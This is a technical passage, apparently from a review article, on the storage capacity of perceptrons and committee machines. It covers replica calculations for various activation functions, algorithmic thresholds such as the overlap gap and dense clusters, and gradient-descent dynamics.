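With many hidden units, reversing a wrong majority takes only a small total correction. A wrong majority typically wins by about √K votes, so about √K/2 units have to change sides. Enough units have totals within about 1/√K of zero that the squared corrections sum to only about √K × (1/K) = 1/√K. The capacity in the single-overlap theory is the inverse of the average correction, so it grows like √K. With constants included, it is √(72K/π). For 10,000 hidden units this is about 480 patterns per weight, well above the Mitchison–Durbin bound of 19.

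Stojnic (2024) writes in *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* that both groups recognized this contradiction. They then allowed one step of replica symmetry breaking, which lowers the capacity. For three hidden units, it falls from 4.02 to about 3. The single-overlap description already fails at a load of 1.8, well before the solutions run out.

### Counting cells

Monasson and Zecchina found how the capacity of the tree grows with K by counting the cells that make up most of the solution space. The number of these cells is the total volume of solutions divided by the volume of a typical cell.

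For large K and large loads, the total volume is about e^(−Nπ²α²/256), which follows from a formula derived in the next part of this section. The size of a cell follows from Cover's count. Each hidden unit sees P = αN patterns with only N/K weights, a load of αK. The patterns cut the sphere of that unit's weights into about (eαK)^(N/K) cones, so a typical cell, which combines one cone from each of the K units, has a volume of about K^(−N) to leading order. Hence

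(1/N) ln(number of cells) ≈ ln K − π²α²/256.

As with the solutions of the binary perceptron, the number of cells cannot be a fraction between zero and one. The solutions run out when the right-hand side reaches zero, at a load of

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(ln K).

For 10,000 hidden units this gives about 15, which is below the bound of 19. The formula drops terms of order ln α from the count of cells, so it describes the growth for very wide networks but not the value for small ones. For K = 3, for example, it gives 5.3, while the one-step calculation gives about 3.

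Monasson and Zecchina also counted all non-empty cells, not only those that dominate the volume. To leading order, this second count reaches zero at the same load. In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* (1995), they also tested the assumption behind both counts. The assumption is slightly unstable at any finite K, but the instability shrinks as 1/K, so they expect the growth law to be exact in the limit. For the parity machine, the same method gives a capacity of log₂ K, which reaches the Mitchison–Durbin bound to leading order, while the committee falls short of the bound by a factor that grows with K.

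### Wide trees as perceptrons with a different overlap

Modern networks rarely use sign units, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. They use smooth functions such as tanh, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. These units have no cells to count, but a different simplification applies when K is large.

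In Gardner's calculation for the perceptron, the covariance between the output totals of two weight settings is their overlap q. Now take two weight settings of a tree whose hidden units have overlap q. For a random pattern, the totals of hidden unit l under the two settings are standard normal variables x and y with correlation q. The output total adds up K such units, and the units are independent because they see separate inputs. By the central limit theorem, the output totals are jointly Gaussian when K is large, with covariance

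Δ(q) = Cov[φ(x), φ(y)].

The mean of the output total is zero if φ is an odd function, or if half of the constants c_l are +1 and the other half −1. Physicists call Δ(q) a kernel. The geometric part of the calculation does not change. Each hidden unit's weights lie on their own sphere of dimension N/K, and the K spheres together contribute the same term as one sphere of dimension N. The single-overlap entropy at margin κ is therefore

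φ_entropy = min over q of { α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √Δ(q) t)/√(Δ(1) − Δ(q))) + ½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) }.

This is Gardner's formula with Δ(q) in place of q in the pattern term. Annesi and colleagues show that the replacement also holds for any distribution of overlaps, so Parisi's equations carry over to the wide tree. In the theory of wide networks with random weights, the same kernel gives the covariance between a network's outputs for two inputs with overlap q. Here, q is the overlap between two weight settings applied to the same input.

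The activation function enters the problem only through Δ. For the identity, Δ(q) = q, and the tree has the capacity of a perceptron. For sign units Δ(q) = (2/π) arcsin q, and for the error function erf it is (2/π) arcsin(2q/3). For ReLU units it is

Δ(q) = √(1 − q²)/(2π) + (q/π) arctan √((1 + q)/(1 − q)) − 1/(2π).

### Why the capacity per weight stays finite

The capacity depends on how Δ behaves when two solutions are almost identical. The table gives Δ(q)/Δ(1), the correlation between the output totals of two networks whose weights have overlap q.

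| Weight overlap q | Output correlation, sign units | Output correlation, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.713 | 0.867 |
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.986 |
| 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.99985 |

When 1 − q falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the outputs of the ReLU networks come 100 times closer to perfect correlation, but those of the sign networks come only 10 times closer. A small rotation by an angle θ changes each ReLU output by an amount proportional to θ. With sign units, it flips a fraction θ/π of the hidden outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The variance of the change in the total output is then proportional to θ instead of θ², so it is much larger when θ is small.

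Let δ = 1 − q. Near q = 1, the geometric part of the entropy is about 1/(2δ), and the pattern part at κ = 0 is about −α/(4(1 − Δ(q)/Δ(1))). For sign units, the magnitude of the pattern part grows only like 1/√δ, so the geometric part dominates as δ → 0. The minimum therefore stays at a finite distance from q = 1, at δ = 128/(π²α²), where the entropy is −π²α²/256. This entropy gives the total volume used in the count of cells. Under the wide-network formula alone, the volume would remain nonzero at every load, and the limit that depends on K comes only from the count of cells.

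For ReLU and smooth units, 1 − Δ(q)/Δ(1) is about rδ, where r is the mean square of the derivative φ′ divided by the variance of φ, both for a standard normal input. Both parts of the entropy now grow like 1/δ, and the volume closes at

α_c = 2r = 2 E[φ′²]/Var[φ]

at κ = 0. For ReLU units, the derivative is 1 half of the time, so E[φ′²] = ½. The variance is ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341, and the capacity is 2π/(π − 1), or about 2.934. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, derived the formula for activation functions in general. They showed that the capacity stays finite whenever φ has a derivative in a weak sense, which allows kinks but not jumps, and both φ and φ′ have a finite mean square.

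Their derivation also shows that r is an average degree. Any such φ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree, and r is the average of their degrees, weighted by each polynomial's share of the variance. Any nonlinearity adds higher degrees and raises the single-overlap capacity at zero margin, which is 2 for a linear unit (r = 1) and 4 for a quadratic unit (r = 2).

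At larger margins, nonlinearity can lower the capacity. The capacity at margin κ is r times Gardner's capacity at margin κ/σ, where σ² is the variance of φ. ReLU units have σ = 0.58, so a margin of 0.5 at the output is like a margin of 0.86 in a perceptron. The formula gives 0.90 patterns per weight, slightly below the perceptron's 0.96 at margin 0.5.

Tree committees also model single biological neurons, with each hidden unit standing for one branch of the dendrite. Some branches respond to strong input with a sudden spike. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan suggest that these spikes may be useful because they let the capacity grow with the number of branches. The two also considered inputs that are mostly zero. In the limit of very sparse inputs, the capacity with erf or tanh units falls to the perceptron's value of 2, because these functions are nearly linear when the summed input is small. The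 capacity with ReLU units does not change, because ReLU has the same shape at every scale.

### Capacities by activation function

The formula 2r assumes that all pairs of solutions have the same overlap. This assumption fails for every nonlinear activation function considered here, for the same reason it fails for negative margins. At capacity, the single-overlap theory puts half of the patterns exactly on the decision boundary, which is r patterns per weight. For ReLU units, N weights would have to satisfy 1.47N equations.

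The table shows how the capacity at κ = 0 changes as the theory allows more values of the overlap. The swish function is a smooth variant of ReLU, equal to x/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Activation | Single overlap unstable above | Single overlap | Two overlaps | Three overlaps | Full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.653 | 2.6504 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.374 | 2.373 |
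| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | – | 2.384 |
| Quadratic | – | 4 | 3.375 | 3.367 | – |

Each step lowers the value because allowing more overlaps can only lower the entropy, as with negative margins, so the entropy reaches minus infinity at a lower load.

Annesi and colleagues calculated the last column using full replica symmetry breaking, with the pressure extrapolation they also used for negative margins. For ReLU units, the first correction removes 9% of the capacity, and all further corrections together remove another 0.5%. For tanh, the first correction removes 2%. Solutions are still far apart at capacity. In the two-overlap theory for ReLU units, solutions from different clusters have an overlap of 0.757 at that point, an angle of about 41 degrees.

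The corrections matter most for activation functions with a large average degree. When the activation function is a single Hermite polynomial of degree k, the single-overlap capacity is 2k, but Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found that the two-overlap capacity grows more slowly than the logarithm of k. A polynomial of high degree oscillates many times, which breaks up the solution space.

Stojnic reached the same numbers with a different method, an extension of the comparison method he used for the perceptron. His "lifted" version adds a sequence of parameters corresponding to the steps of replica symmetry breaking. For wide trees, the first two levels reproduce the capacities with one and two overlaps, and the third gives the values in the three-overlap column. The third level changes the result by at most 0.4%, so the sequence converges quickly.

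For narrow trees with sign units, Stojnic proved that the replica-symmetric capacities of 1992 are upper bounds for any odd number of hidden units, and a refined version of the method lowered these bounds. A companion paper, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024), shows that with linear units the capacity is exactly the perceptron's at every width. For ReLU and quadratic units, it gives upper bounds for any even number of hidden units. As with negative margins, the solution space is not convex, so the argument for a matching lower bound does not apply.

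### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, all hidden units read the same inputs, so their outputs for a pattern are no longer independent. The theory needs a new quantity, the overlap between the weight vectors of two different units in the same solution, with its sign reversed if the two units have opposite constants c_l. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, explain why this overlap has to be of order 1/K. There are K(K − 1) ordered pairs of units, so if each pair had an overlap of order 1, the variance of the output total would grow without limit as K increases. They study labels that come from another network, but the same argument applies to random labels.

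Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the replica method to calculate the overlap for random labels. It equals −1/(K − 1) at every load and margin, and for every activation function they consider. This is the lowest overlap that every pair among K vectors can share, so the weight vectors, each multiplied by its constant c_l, add up to zero.

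The reason is the linear part of the activation function. Split φ(x) into a constant, a linear term ax and a nonlinear remainder, where a is the mean of φ′. The linear terms of all the hidden units add up to a single perceptron whose weight vector is proportional to c_1w_1 + … + c_Kw_K. This perceptron has only N adjustable parameters, but the network has to fit αNK patterns. When K is large, the perceptron can match almost none of them and adds effectively random noise to the output. Setting its weight vector to zero removes the noise and uses only N of the network's NK degrees of freedom.

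Removing the linear part changes the kernel to Δ(q) − a²q, and the single-overlap capacity at κ = 0 becomes

α_c = 2 (E[φ′²] − a²)/(Var[φ] − a²).

For ReLU units, a = ½, which gives 2 × 0.25/0.0908, or about 5.50 patterns per weight. In terms of Hermite polynomials, the capacity is still twice the average degree, but the average now excludes degree one, so the capacity is at least 4. A quadratic unit has no linear part to remove, so its capacity is the same in both architectures.

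| Activation | Tree, single overlap | Tree, two overlaps | Fully connected, single overlap | Fully connected, two overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | 4 | 3.375 |

Allowing two overlaps lowers the fully connected capacity by 31% for ReLU units and 42% for erf units, much more than in the tree. ReLU units store more than erf units in a tree but less in a fully connected network. Full connection raises the number of patterns per weight by less than a factor of two, but it multiplies the number of weights by K. With 10,000 inputs and 100 ReLU units, the two-overlap values correspond to about 27,000 patterns for the tree and 3.8 million for the fully connected network. With sign units, the capacity per weight grows like √(ln K) in both networks.

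### Swapping hidden units

Swapping two hidden units with the same constant c_l does not change the function a fully connected network computes. With 100 hidden units, half of them with c_l = +1, every solution therefore has about 10^129 equivalent copies. This number is too small to affect the capacity, because its logarithm divided by the number of weights, NK, goes to zero as N grows. The important question is whether one can move from a solution to its copies without leaving the solution space.

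At low loads, the permuted copies of a solution lie in the same connected region. The overlap q between the first hidden unit in one solution and the first hidden unit in another is then zero, because a unit's number carries no information about its weights. Above a certain load, the region splits, the copies lie in different pieces, and two solutions from the same piece have q > 0. Physicists call this permutation symmetry breaking.

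The load where it happens follows from the entropy at small q. The geometric part starts as q²/4. With the linear term gone from the kernel, the pattern part also starts with a term in q², which is negative and proportional to α and to b², where b is the mean of the second derivative φ″. The two cancel at

α = π (Var[φ] − a²)/(2b²).

Beyond this load, a positive q gives a lower entropy than q = 0. The formula gives a load of 0.897 for ReLU units and 0.785 for quadratic units. Nishiyama and Ohzeki find that q starts to rise gradually from zero at these loads.

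For odd activation functions such as erf, b is zero, so q = 0 remains a local minimum at every load and the overlap can only change by a jump. A second minimum, with q of about 0.41, appears at a load of 3.95. It becomes lower than the minimum at q = 0 at a load of 4.14, where the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.59. The two-overlap capacity is 4.186, so an erf network keeps its permutation symmetry over almost the whole range of loads where solutions exist.

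In all three cases, replica symmetry breaks at the same load as permutation symmetry, which is why the single-overlap values for the fully connected network are far off. For ReLU units, the single overlap fails at loads of 0.897 and above, far below the capacity of 5.5 that it predicts.

Unlike the results for trees, these values rest on the replica method alone. Nishiyama and Ohzeki tested them on networks with 10,000 weights, trained on random labels with a variant of gradient descent. They found no perfect fits above the predicted capacity, so the experiments did not refute the theory. Training stopped succeeding below the capacity, and far below it for ReLU units. The overlap they measured between different hidden units after training approached −1/(K − 1) as the load increased.

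## Why efficient search can fail below capacity

The capacity determines whether a solution exists, but finding one is a separate problem. For continuous weights and a margin κ of zero or more, efficient algorithms provably find solutions up to Gardner's capacity. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* describes the standard method, which is to let w lie anywhere inside the sphere, solve the resulting convex problem, and then stretch w to length √N. The constraints still hold after stretching because κ is not negative.

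This shortcut fails for binary weights and for negative margins. In both cases, known algorithms can stop finding solutions at loads where many solutions still exist.

### How far algorithms get with binary weights

At κ = 0, the binary perceptron has solutions up to a load of 0.833. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), fast algorithms find them up to about 0.75, and sometimes up to 0.77. The 0.75 and 0.77 figures come from simulations, mostly of message-passing heuristics that estimate which value each weight should take. The proved guarantees are much lower. Kim and Roche showed in 1998 that a simple majority-vote algorithm finds solutions up to a load of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou later reached 0.1 with a different method.

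Jo and Lee (2026) raised the proved value to 0.327 in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*. Their algorithm is online, meaning it sets the weights one at a time. For each weight, it reads the matching input entry of every pattern, chooses +1 or −1, and never revises the choice.

As the algorithm runs, the partial sum that will become a pattern's stability moves like a random walk, and a good choice of signs adds an upward drift. Each sign applies to all the patterns at once, which limits the drift. Jo and Lee show that its mean square, averaged over the patterns, can be at most 2/(πα). E is the smallest mean square drift that guarantees that a Brownian path, the continuous version of a random walk, ends above κ. The online threshold is then 2/(πE). At κ = 0, a computer-assisted proof places E between 1.736 and 1.944, and the threshold between 0.327 and 0.367.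 An online algorithm, which never revises its choices, cannot succeed reliably above that range. Algorithms that do revise their choices can, as the heuristics show in practice.

### Rare dense clusters

Gong and Li proved that typical solutions are isolated at every positive load, so it is surprising that efficient search ever succeeds. When an algorithm improves the weights step by step, nothing indicates that it is getting close to an isolated solution.

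The accepted explanation is that algorithms find atypical solutions, which have many other solutions nearby. A small margin is enough to guarantee such neighbors. Suppose a network has a million binary weights and 500,000 patterns, and some weight vector gives every pattern a stability of at least 0.02. Flipping one weight changes a stability by 2|x|/√N, where x is the matching input entry. The largest of the 5 × 10¹¹ entries is only about 7, so no stability changes by more than about 0.014, and all million vectors that differ from this one in a single weight are also solutions at κ = 0. The capacity at a margin of 0.02 is only slightly below 0.833, so such vectors exist at almost every load where there are any solutions. They are exponentially rare among solutions, so a solution drawn at random is almost never one of them.

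Carlo Baldassi and coworkers worked out this picture in 2015 with the replica method. They favored solutions with a high local entropy, which is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of other solutions at a given distance. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* reviews the results. At low loads, the densest solutions belong to clusters that extend over large distances. Beyond a load of about 0.77, the number of solutions around the densest ones no longer rises steadily with distance, which suggests that the clusters have broken into separate pieces. The most efficient algorithms stop working at about the same load. In simulations, the solutions these algorithms find lie in dense regions, and the stabilities of their patterns do not follow the distribution predicted for typical solutions.

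Part of this picture has been proved for the symmetric binary perceptron, where each output must lie between −κ and κ. Abbe, Li and Sly showed that at low loads a connected cluster of solutions spans nearly the whole cube, and that an efficient algorithm can find it.

### The overlap gap property

Even where solutions are plentiful, there may be no pairs of them at some intermediate distance. The pair count from the second-moment method shows this for the symmetric model. At κ = 1 and a load of 1.75, below the capacity of 1.82, the expected number of pairs of solutions that agree on a fraction β of their weights shrinks exponentially with N for every β between 0.92 and 0.998. In a large network, any two solutions therefore agree on either more than 99.8% of their weights or less than 92%. This is an example of the overlap gap property.

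Stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, fail because of the gap. Suppose we turn one data set into an unrelated one through a fixed number of small steps, run the algorithm on every intermediate data set, and compare each output with the first. The agreement starts at 100%. If the algorithm solves every data set, the agreement must end at or below about 66%, because a similar count shows that solutions of two unrelated data sets agree on at most about that share of their weights. The gap excludes agreement between 92% and 99.8%, so the agreement must fall from above 99.8% to below 92% in a single step, which is too large a change for a stable algorithm.

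It can't take a value in between. Two similar weight vectors are even less likely to fit two different data sets than to fit the same one, so the gap persists at every step. To fit every data set, the algorithm would have to change more than 7% of its output weights in a single step. A stable algorithm does not do this, so it must fail on at least one of the data sets. Since the number of data sets is fixed, the probability that it fails on a random one can't go to zero.

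*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) extended this argument from pairs to groups of m solutions whose overlaps all lie in a narrow range. A gap for pairs implies a gap for larger groups, so considering larger groups can only lower the load at which a gap appears. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting limits for small κ. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee, by Bansal and Spencer, works up to loads of order κ². The gap for large groups appears at loads of order κ² log(1/κ), while the capacity is about 1/log₂(1/κ). At κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to a load of about 0.14, but the algorithm's guarantee is of order 0.0001. In this regime, if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm, stable or not, does much better than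 Bansal and Spencer's.

Some problems with an overlap gap can still be solved efficiently. Systems of linear equations over bits can have such a gap, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Some shortest-path problems are another example.

### Can any algorithm find an isolated solution?

The dense-cluster explanation assumes that efficient algorithms cannot find isolated solutions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (April 2026) proved a version of this for every load and margin. A stable algorithm finds an isolated solution of the binary perceptron with probability at most about 0.842. If it finds some solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated goes to zero.

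Their proof does not use the overlap gap property. Suppose that the algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s, and that we then change the data by a tiny random amount. The output barely moves, so with probability about s the new data have exactly one solution near the old output. Because the change is random, it is uncertain which nearby weight vector that solution is, so we can divide the nearby vectors into two groups that each contain a solution with probability at least s/3.

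Nearby vectors have similar stabilities, so a solution in one group makes a solution in the other more likely. Loren Pitt's correlation inequality for Gaussian variables then implies that both groups contain a solution with probability at least (s/3)(2s/3) = 2s²/9. When this happens, there is more than one solution nearby. So 2s²/9 can't exceed 1 − s, which gives the bound of 0.842.

This constant does not rule out an algorithm that finds isolated solutions most of the time, and it is unclear whether Jo and Lee's algorithm is stable in the required sense. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* resolved both issues for online algorithms in November 2026 by proving that their probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero. Once only a few weights remain, at most one choice of their signs can complete an isolated solution, because two completions would be close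 neighbors, so the algorithm has to get every remaining sign right. The input entries for the remaining weights are statistically interchangeable, so a successful algorithm could do about as well by choosing each remaining sign as if that weight came next. The proof then shows that this procedure rarely leads to a unique completion.

### Estimates of the algorithmic threshold

These theorems describe which solutions algorithms can find, but they do not give the load at which efficient search for binary weights fails. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) proposes a value for that load using the lifted comparison method. The method reproduces the capacity when its parameters are in decreasing order, and the paper drops this requirement. For the one-sided model at κ = 0, the second level of the method still gives the capacity of 0.833. The estimate then falls with each further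 level and reaches 0.7764 at the fifth, where it has nearly converged. Stojnic conjectures that the limit is the algorithmic threshold.

*Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (Stojnic, 2026) applies the same procedure to the symmetric model at κ = 1. The second level gives the capacity, 1.816, and the seventh gives 1.6021, with a projected limit between 1.59 and 1.60. A later paper, *Ultrametric OGP* (Stojnic, 2026), gives the seventh-level value as 1.6093. It also compares the estimates with overlap gaps for groups of solutions arranged like a family tree, in which members of the same branch are closer to one another than to the rest. Gaps for trees with one and two levels appear at loads of at most 1.6578 and 1.6219, close to the 1.6576 and 1.6218 given by the third and fourth levels of the lifted method.

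| Limit | One-sided, κ = 0 | Symmetric, κ = 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.833 | 1.816 | Theorem |
| Overlap gap for pairs | – | at most 1.71 | Rigorous bound |
| Overlap gap for triples | – | at most 1.667 | Rigorous bound |
| Overlap gap for two-level trees | – | at most 1.622 | Rigorous bound, evaluated numerically |
| Stojnic's projected limit | 0.775–0.776 | 1.59–1.60 | Conjecture |
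| Dense clusters break up | 0.77–0.78 | 1.58 | Replica prediction |
| Best algorithms in simulations | 0.75–0.77 | – | Observation |
| Online algorithms | 0.327–0.367 | – | Theorem |

Stojnic estimates that the algorithmic threshold is about 93% of capacity in the one-sided model and 88% in the symmetric one. Both estimates are close to the replica predictions for the dense clusters. The agreement between these separate methods is the main evidence for the values, since nobody has proved that efficient algorithms work up to them or fail beyond them.

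### A perceptron with an adjustable gap

Benedetti and colleagues study the square-wave perceptron, which has binary weights and an output that switches between +1 and −1 each time w·x/√N rises by δ. As δ shrinks, the capacity approaches 1, the most that binary weights allow, while the load at which an overlap gap appears goes to zero.

When δ is very small, even two similar weight vectors give almost independent outputs, so each vector fits P = αN random labels with probability 2^(−αN), nearly independently of the others. There are at most about 2^(2.54N) groups of 20 vectors in which each pair agrees on 99% of its weights, because there are 2^N choices for the first vector and at most 2^(0.081N) for each of the other 19. All 20 fit the labels with probability of about 2^(−20αN), so no such group of solutions exists at loads α above 0.127. For larger groups of more similar vectors, this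 limit approaches zero. At a load of 0.5, a large network has about 2^(0.5N) solutions, but the overlap gap prevents stable algorithms from finding them. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that problems this hard could be useful in cryptography.

### Incremental message passing at negative margins

With continuous weights and a negative margin, an algorithm can use the hierarchy of clusters that Parisi's scheme describes. If the members of a cluster have overlap q with one another, the cluster's center has squared length qN. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* constructs a solution by moving from the center of a large cluster to the centers of smaller and smaller ones.

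The method first uses ordinary approximate message passing to find a vector of squared length q_m N, where q_m is the smallest typical overlap. An incremental version then adds many small steps, each nearly perpendicular to the vector built so far, until the squared length reaches q_M N, where q_M is the largest typical overlap. At each step, the function f(q, h) from Parisi's equation determines how strongly to push each pattern, given its current stability h. Finally, a convex optimization removes the small violations that remain.

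The result is shorter than a true solution because q_M is below 1. With q_M = 0.96, rescaling it to full length changes a margin of −0.5 to −0.51. As the load approaches capacity, q_M tends to 1, so this loss disappears.

The incremental stage works only if the typical overlaps fill the whole interval from q_m to q_M, because across a gap the hierarchy has no intermediate clusters to guide the small steps. The theorem assumes that there is no gap and that the minimizing function q(x) is known. Annesi and colleagues use the replica method to check for a gap and to compute q(x). At κ = −0.5 there is no gap near capacity, so the incremental method should reach about 4.7 patterns per weight. For margins of about −1.4 and below, a gap opens before the load reaches capacity, and the guarantee does not apply in the Gardner phase. The problem need not be hard there, since the gap concerns only typical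 pairs of solutions.

At lower loads, where a single overlap describes the solutions, algorithms can sample solutions as well as find one. *Sampling Through Algorithmic Diffusion in Non-Convex Perceptron Problems* (Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a procedure that starts from noise and uses message passing to move gradually toward a random solution. The replica method predicts that, as the load rises, the procedure samples almost uniformly from the solution space until a single overlap no longer describes the solutions or the space breaks into clusters. For binary weights, the same analysis predicts failure at every load, as expected when nearly all solutions are isolated.

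Dense clusters predict where efficient search fails less reliably when the weights are continuous. The local-entropy calculation predicts a load at which the widest clusters break up, but simple algorithms find solutions well beyond it. According to *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, solutions past this load still have many others at every distance from them, up to capacity.

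Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, develop a more general theory that applies whether or not typical overlaps have a gap. It covers Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the data. They prove exactly which distributions of stabilities these algorithms can achieve, on both the sphere and the cube, by solving a control problem for random paths. A new form of incremental message passing achieves these distributions, and an overlap gap for branching trees of solutions rules out any others. The theory gives exact thresholds for optimizing a bounded, continuous score summed over the patterns. Getting a capacity-like number for the binary perceptron still requires solving the control problem numerically.

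### Very negative margins

Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2023), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, compare existence and search rigorously when κ is large and negative. Let Φ(κ) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ, which is the share of the sphere that one pattern excludes. They prove that the capacity for continuous weights is

α_c(κ) ≈ ln|κ| / Φ(κ),

with a relative error that vanishes as κ goes to minus infinity. A rough count gives the same result. Turning w by an angle much smaller than 1/|κ| hardly affects which patterns it violates, so the sphere contains about |κ|^N distinguishable weight vectors. Each pattern multiplies the number that survive by about e^(−Φ(κ)), and they run out when αΦ(κ) = ln|κ|.

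The algorithm of Montanari and colleagues solves one convex problem. It picks a random direction and moves as far as possible in that direction while staying inside the sphere and satisfying every pattern. If the farthest point it reaches lies on the sphere, that point is a solution. They prove that the algorithm works up to a load of 1/Φ(κ) and fails above it. At that load, a random weight vector violates N patterns on average, where N is the number of weights.

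| Margin κ | Threshold of the convex algorithm, 1/Φ(κ) | Capacity, full replica scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.2 | about 4.7 |
| −1.5 | 15.0 | just over 36 |

The two thresholds are equal at κ = 0 and separate as κ becomes negative. For very negative margins, their ratio grows like ln|κ|, which is only 2.3 at κ = −10. The theorem applies only to this algorithm, so a better one might close the gap. In simulations, gradient descent finds solutions at considerably higher loads than this algorithm does.

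For binary weights, efficient algorithms fall much further short of capacity. There are only 2^N weight vectors, so the capacity is about ln 2/Φ(κ). Jo and Lee prove that the online threshold is of order 1/(κ²Φ(κ)), which is below capacity by a factor of order κ². Among algorithms that can examine all the data at once, the best proved one, by Li, Schramm and Zhou, reaches a load of the same order. An overlap gap rules out stable algorithms at loads only a factor of order (ln|κ|)² higher.

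## Gradient descent on perceptrons and committee machines

Most people train neural networks by gradient descent rather than by the specialized algorithms for which theorems exist. Gradient descent can succeed only if solutions exist, and even then its success depends on the shape of the loss between the starting point and the solutions.

### Where descent stops finding solutions

Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems*, define the gradient-descent threshold using a success rate, the fraction of runs in which gradient descent settles at zero loss when the patterns and starting weights are random. This rate is close to one at low loads and close to zero at high loads. The threshold is the load at which it drops in the limit of large N.

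Their loss is half the sum of the squared shortfalls, where the shortfall of pattern μ is

F_μ = max(κ − Δ_μ, 0).

The loss is zero everywhere in the solution space, which Folena and colleagues compare to a lake in a landscape of hills. Gradient descent stops at the boundary of this space, the shore of the lake, so some patterns end up exactly at the margin.

For a positive margin κ, the threshold equals the capacity. Let w* be any solution and q its overlap with the current weight vector w. If w moves along the sphere toward w*, each stability changes at a rate proportional to Δ* − qΔ, where Δ* is the pattern's stability under w*. For a violated pattern, Δ is below κ and Δ* is at least κ, so its stability increases whenever q lies between 0 and 1, and the descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. A random initial w is nearly perpendicular to w*, but every violated pattern moves it toward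 w* because Δ* is positive, so q soon becomes positive.

With a negative margin, moving directly toward a solution can increase a pattern's violation of the margin. For example, if κ = −0.5 and q = 0.5, a pattern with a stability of −0.6 now and −0.4 at the solution has a stability that changes at a rate of −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the violation grows at first. Enough patterns of this kind can create a local minimum where the loss is still positive. Folena and colleagues attribute the failure of descent below capacity to such minima, and they call the range of loads between the threshold and the capacity a hard region. Committee machines can have such minima even at zero margin, because their solution spaces are not convex.

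### Why training slows down near the threshold

Below the threshold, the loss falls exponentially in the late stages of training, but the time this takes grows without limit as the load approaches the threshold. *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm* (2019) explains this through the forces that the patterns exert. Each violated pattern pushes the weights in its own direction, with a strength equal to its shortfall. Under gradient flow, the relative rate at which the loss falls is

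2 × (length of the total push)² / (sum of the squared shortfalls).

If only one pattern is violated, this equals 2, and that pattern's shortfall shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. Above the threshold, descent ends at a point where the shortfalls are still positive but the pushes from the violated patterns cancel exactly. Just below the threshold, the pushes nearly cancel, so the loss falls very slowly even though each push is much larger than their sum.

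For positive margins, the time constant above capacity grows in inverse proportion to the distance from capacity. For negative margins, a scaling argument reported by Folena and colleagues predicts that training time below the threshold grows like (1 − c)^(−3.41), where c is the number of patterns at the margin at the end of training, divided by the number of weights. At the threshold, c reaches 1. Halving 1 − c makes training about ten times longer. Simulations agree with this exponent, but it is hard to make them precise enough for a strict test.

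### From N weights to one

Simulations can locate the threshold only at finite N, so finding it for infinite N requires a theory of the whole training run. Dynamical mean-field theory provides one by replacing the N coupled equations for the weights with an equation for a single typical weight. Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017), in *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, derived this equation by extending the cavity method to dynamics.

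The starting point is gradient flow on the sphere:

dw_i/dt = (1/√N) × (sum over patterns of y_μ x_μi F_μ) − ν(t) w_i.

The term with ν keeps the length of w at √N, which requires ν to equal the sum of Δ_μF_μ divided by N.

Now add one more weight to the network. The patterns push it with a sum of αN terms of random sign. Suppose for a moment that the shortfalls were the same as without the new weight. They would be independent of its input entries, and the sum would be Gaussian noise η(t) with the covariance

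A(t,s) = α ⟨F(t)F(s)⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over patterns. This noise changes slowly, because a pattern far short of the margin at one moment is usually still short a little later.

But the new weight does change the shortfalls. It shifts each stability by an amount of order 1/√N, and the resulting change in the pattern's push acts back on the weight through the same input entry. The entry therefore appears squared, and the αN small changes add up instead of canceling. Part of this feedback is immediate, because raising the stability of a violated pattern weakens its push by the same amount. The rest comes later: a pattern that received a weaker push at time s needs a stronger one afterward. The equation for the new weight is therefore

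dw/dt = −k(t) w(t) + ∫ from 0 to t of M(t,s) w(s) ds + η(t).

The coefficient k(t) is ν(t) plus the number of violated patterns per weight, and the memory kernel M(t,s) measures the delayed feedback. The new weight is no different from the others, so the equation holds for all of them.

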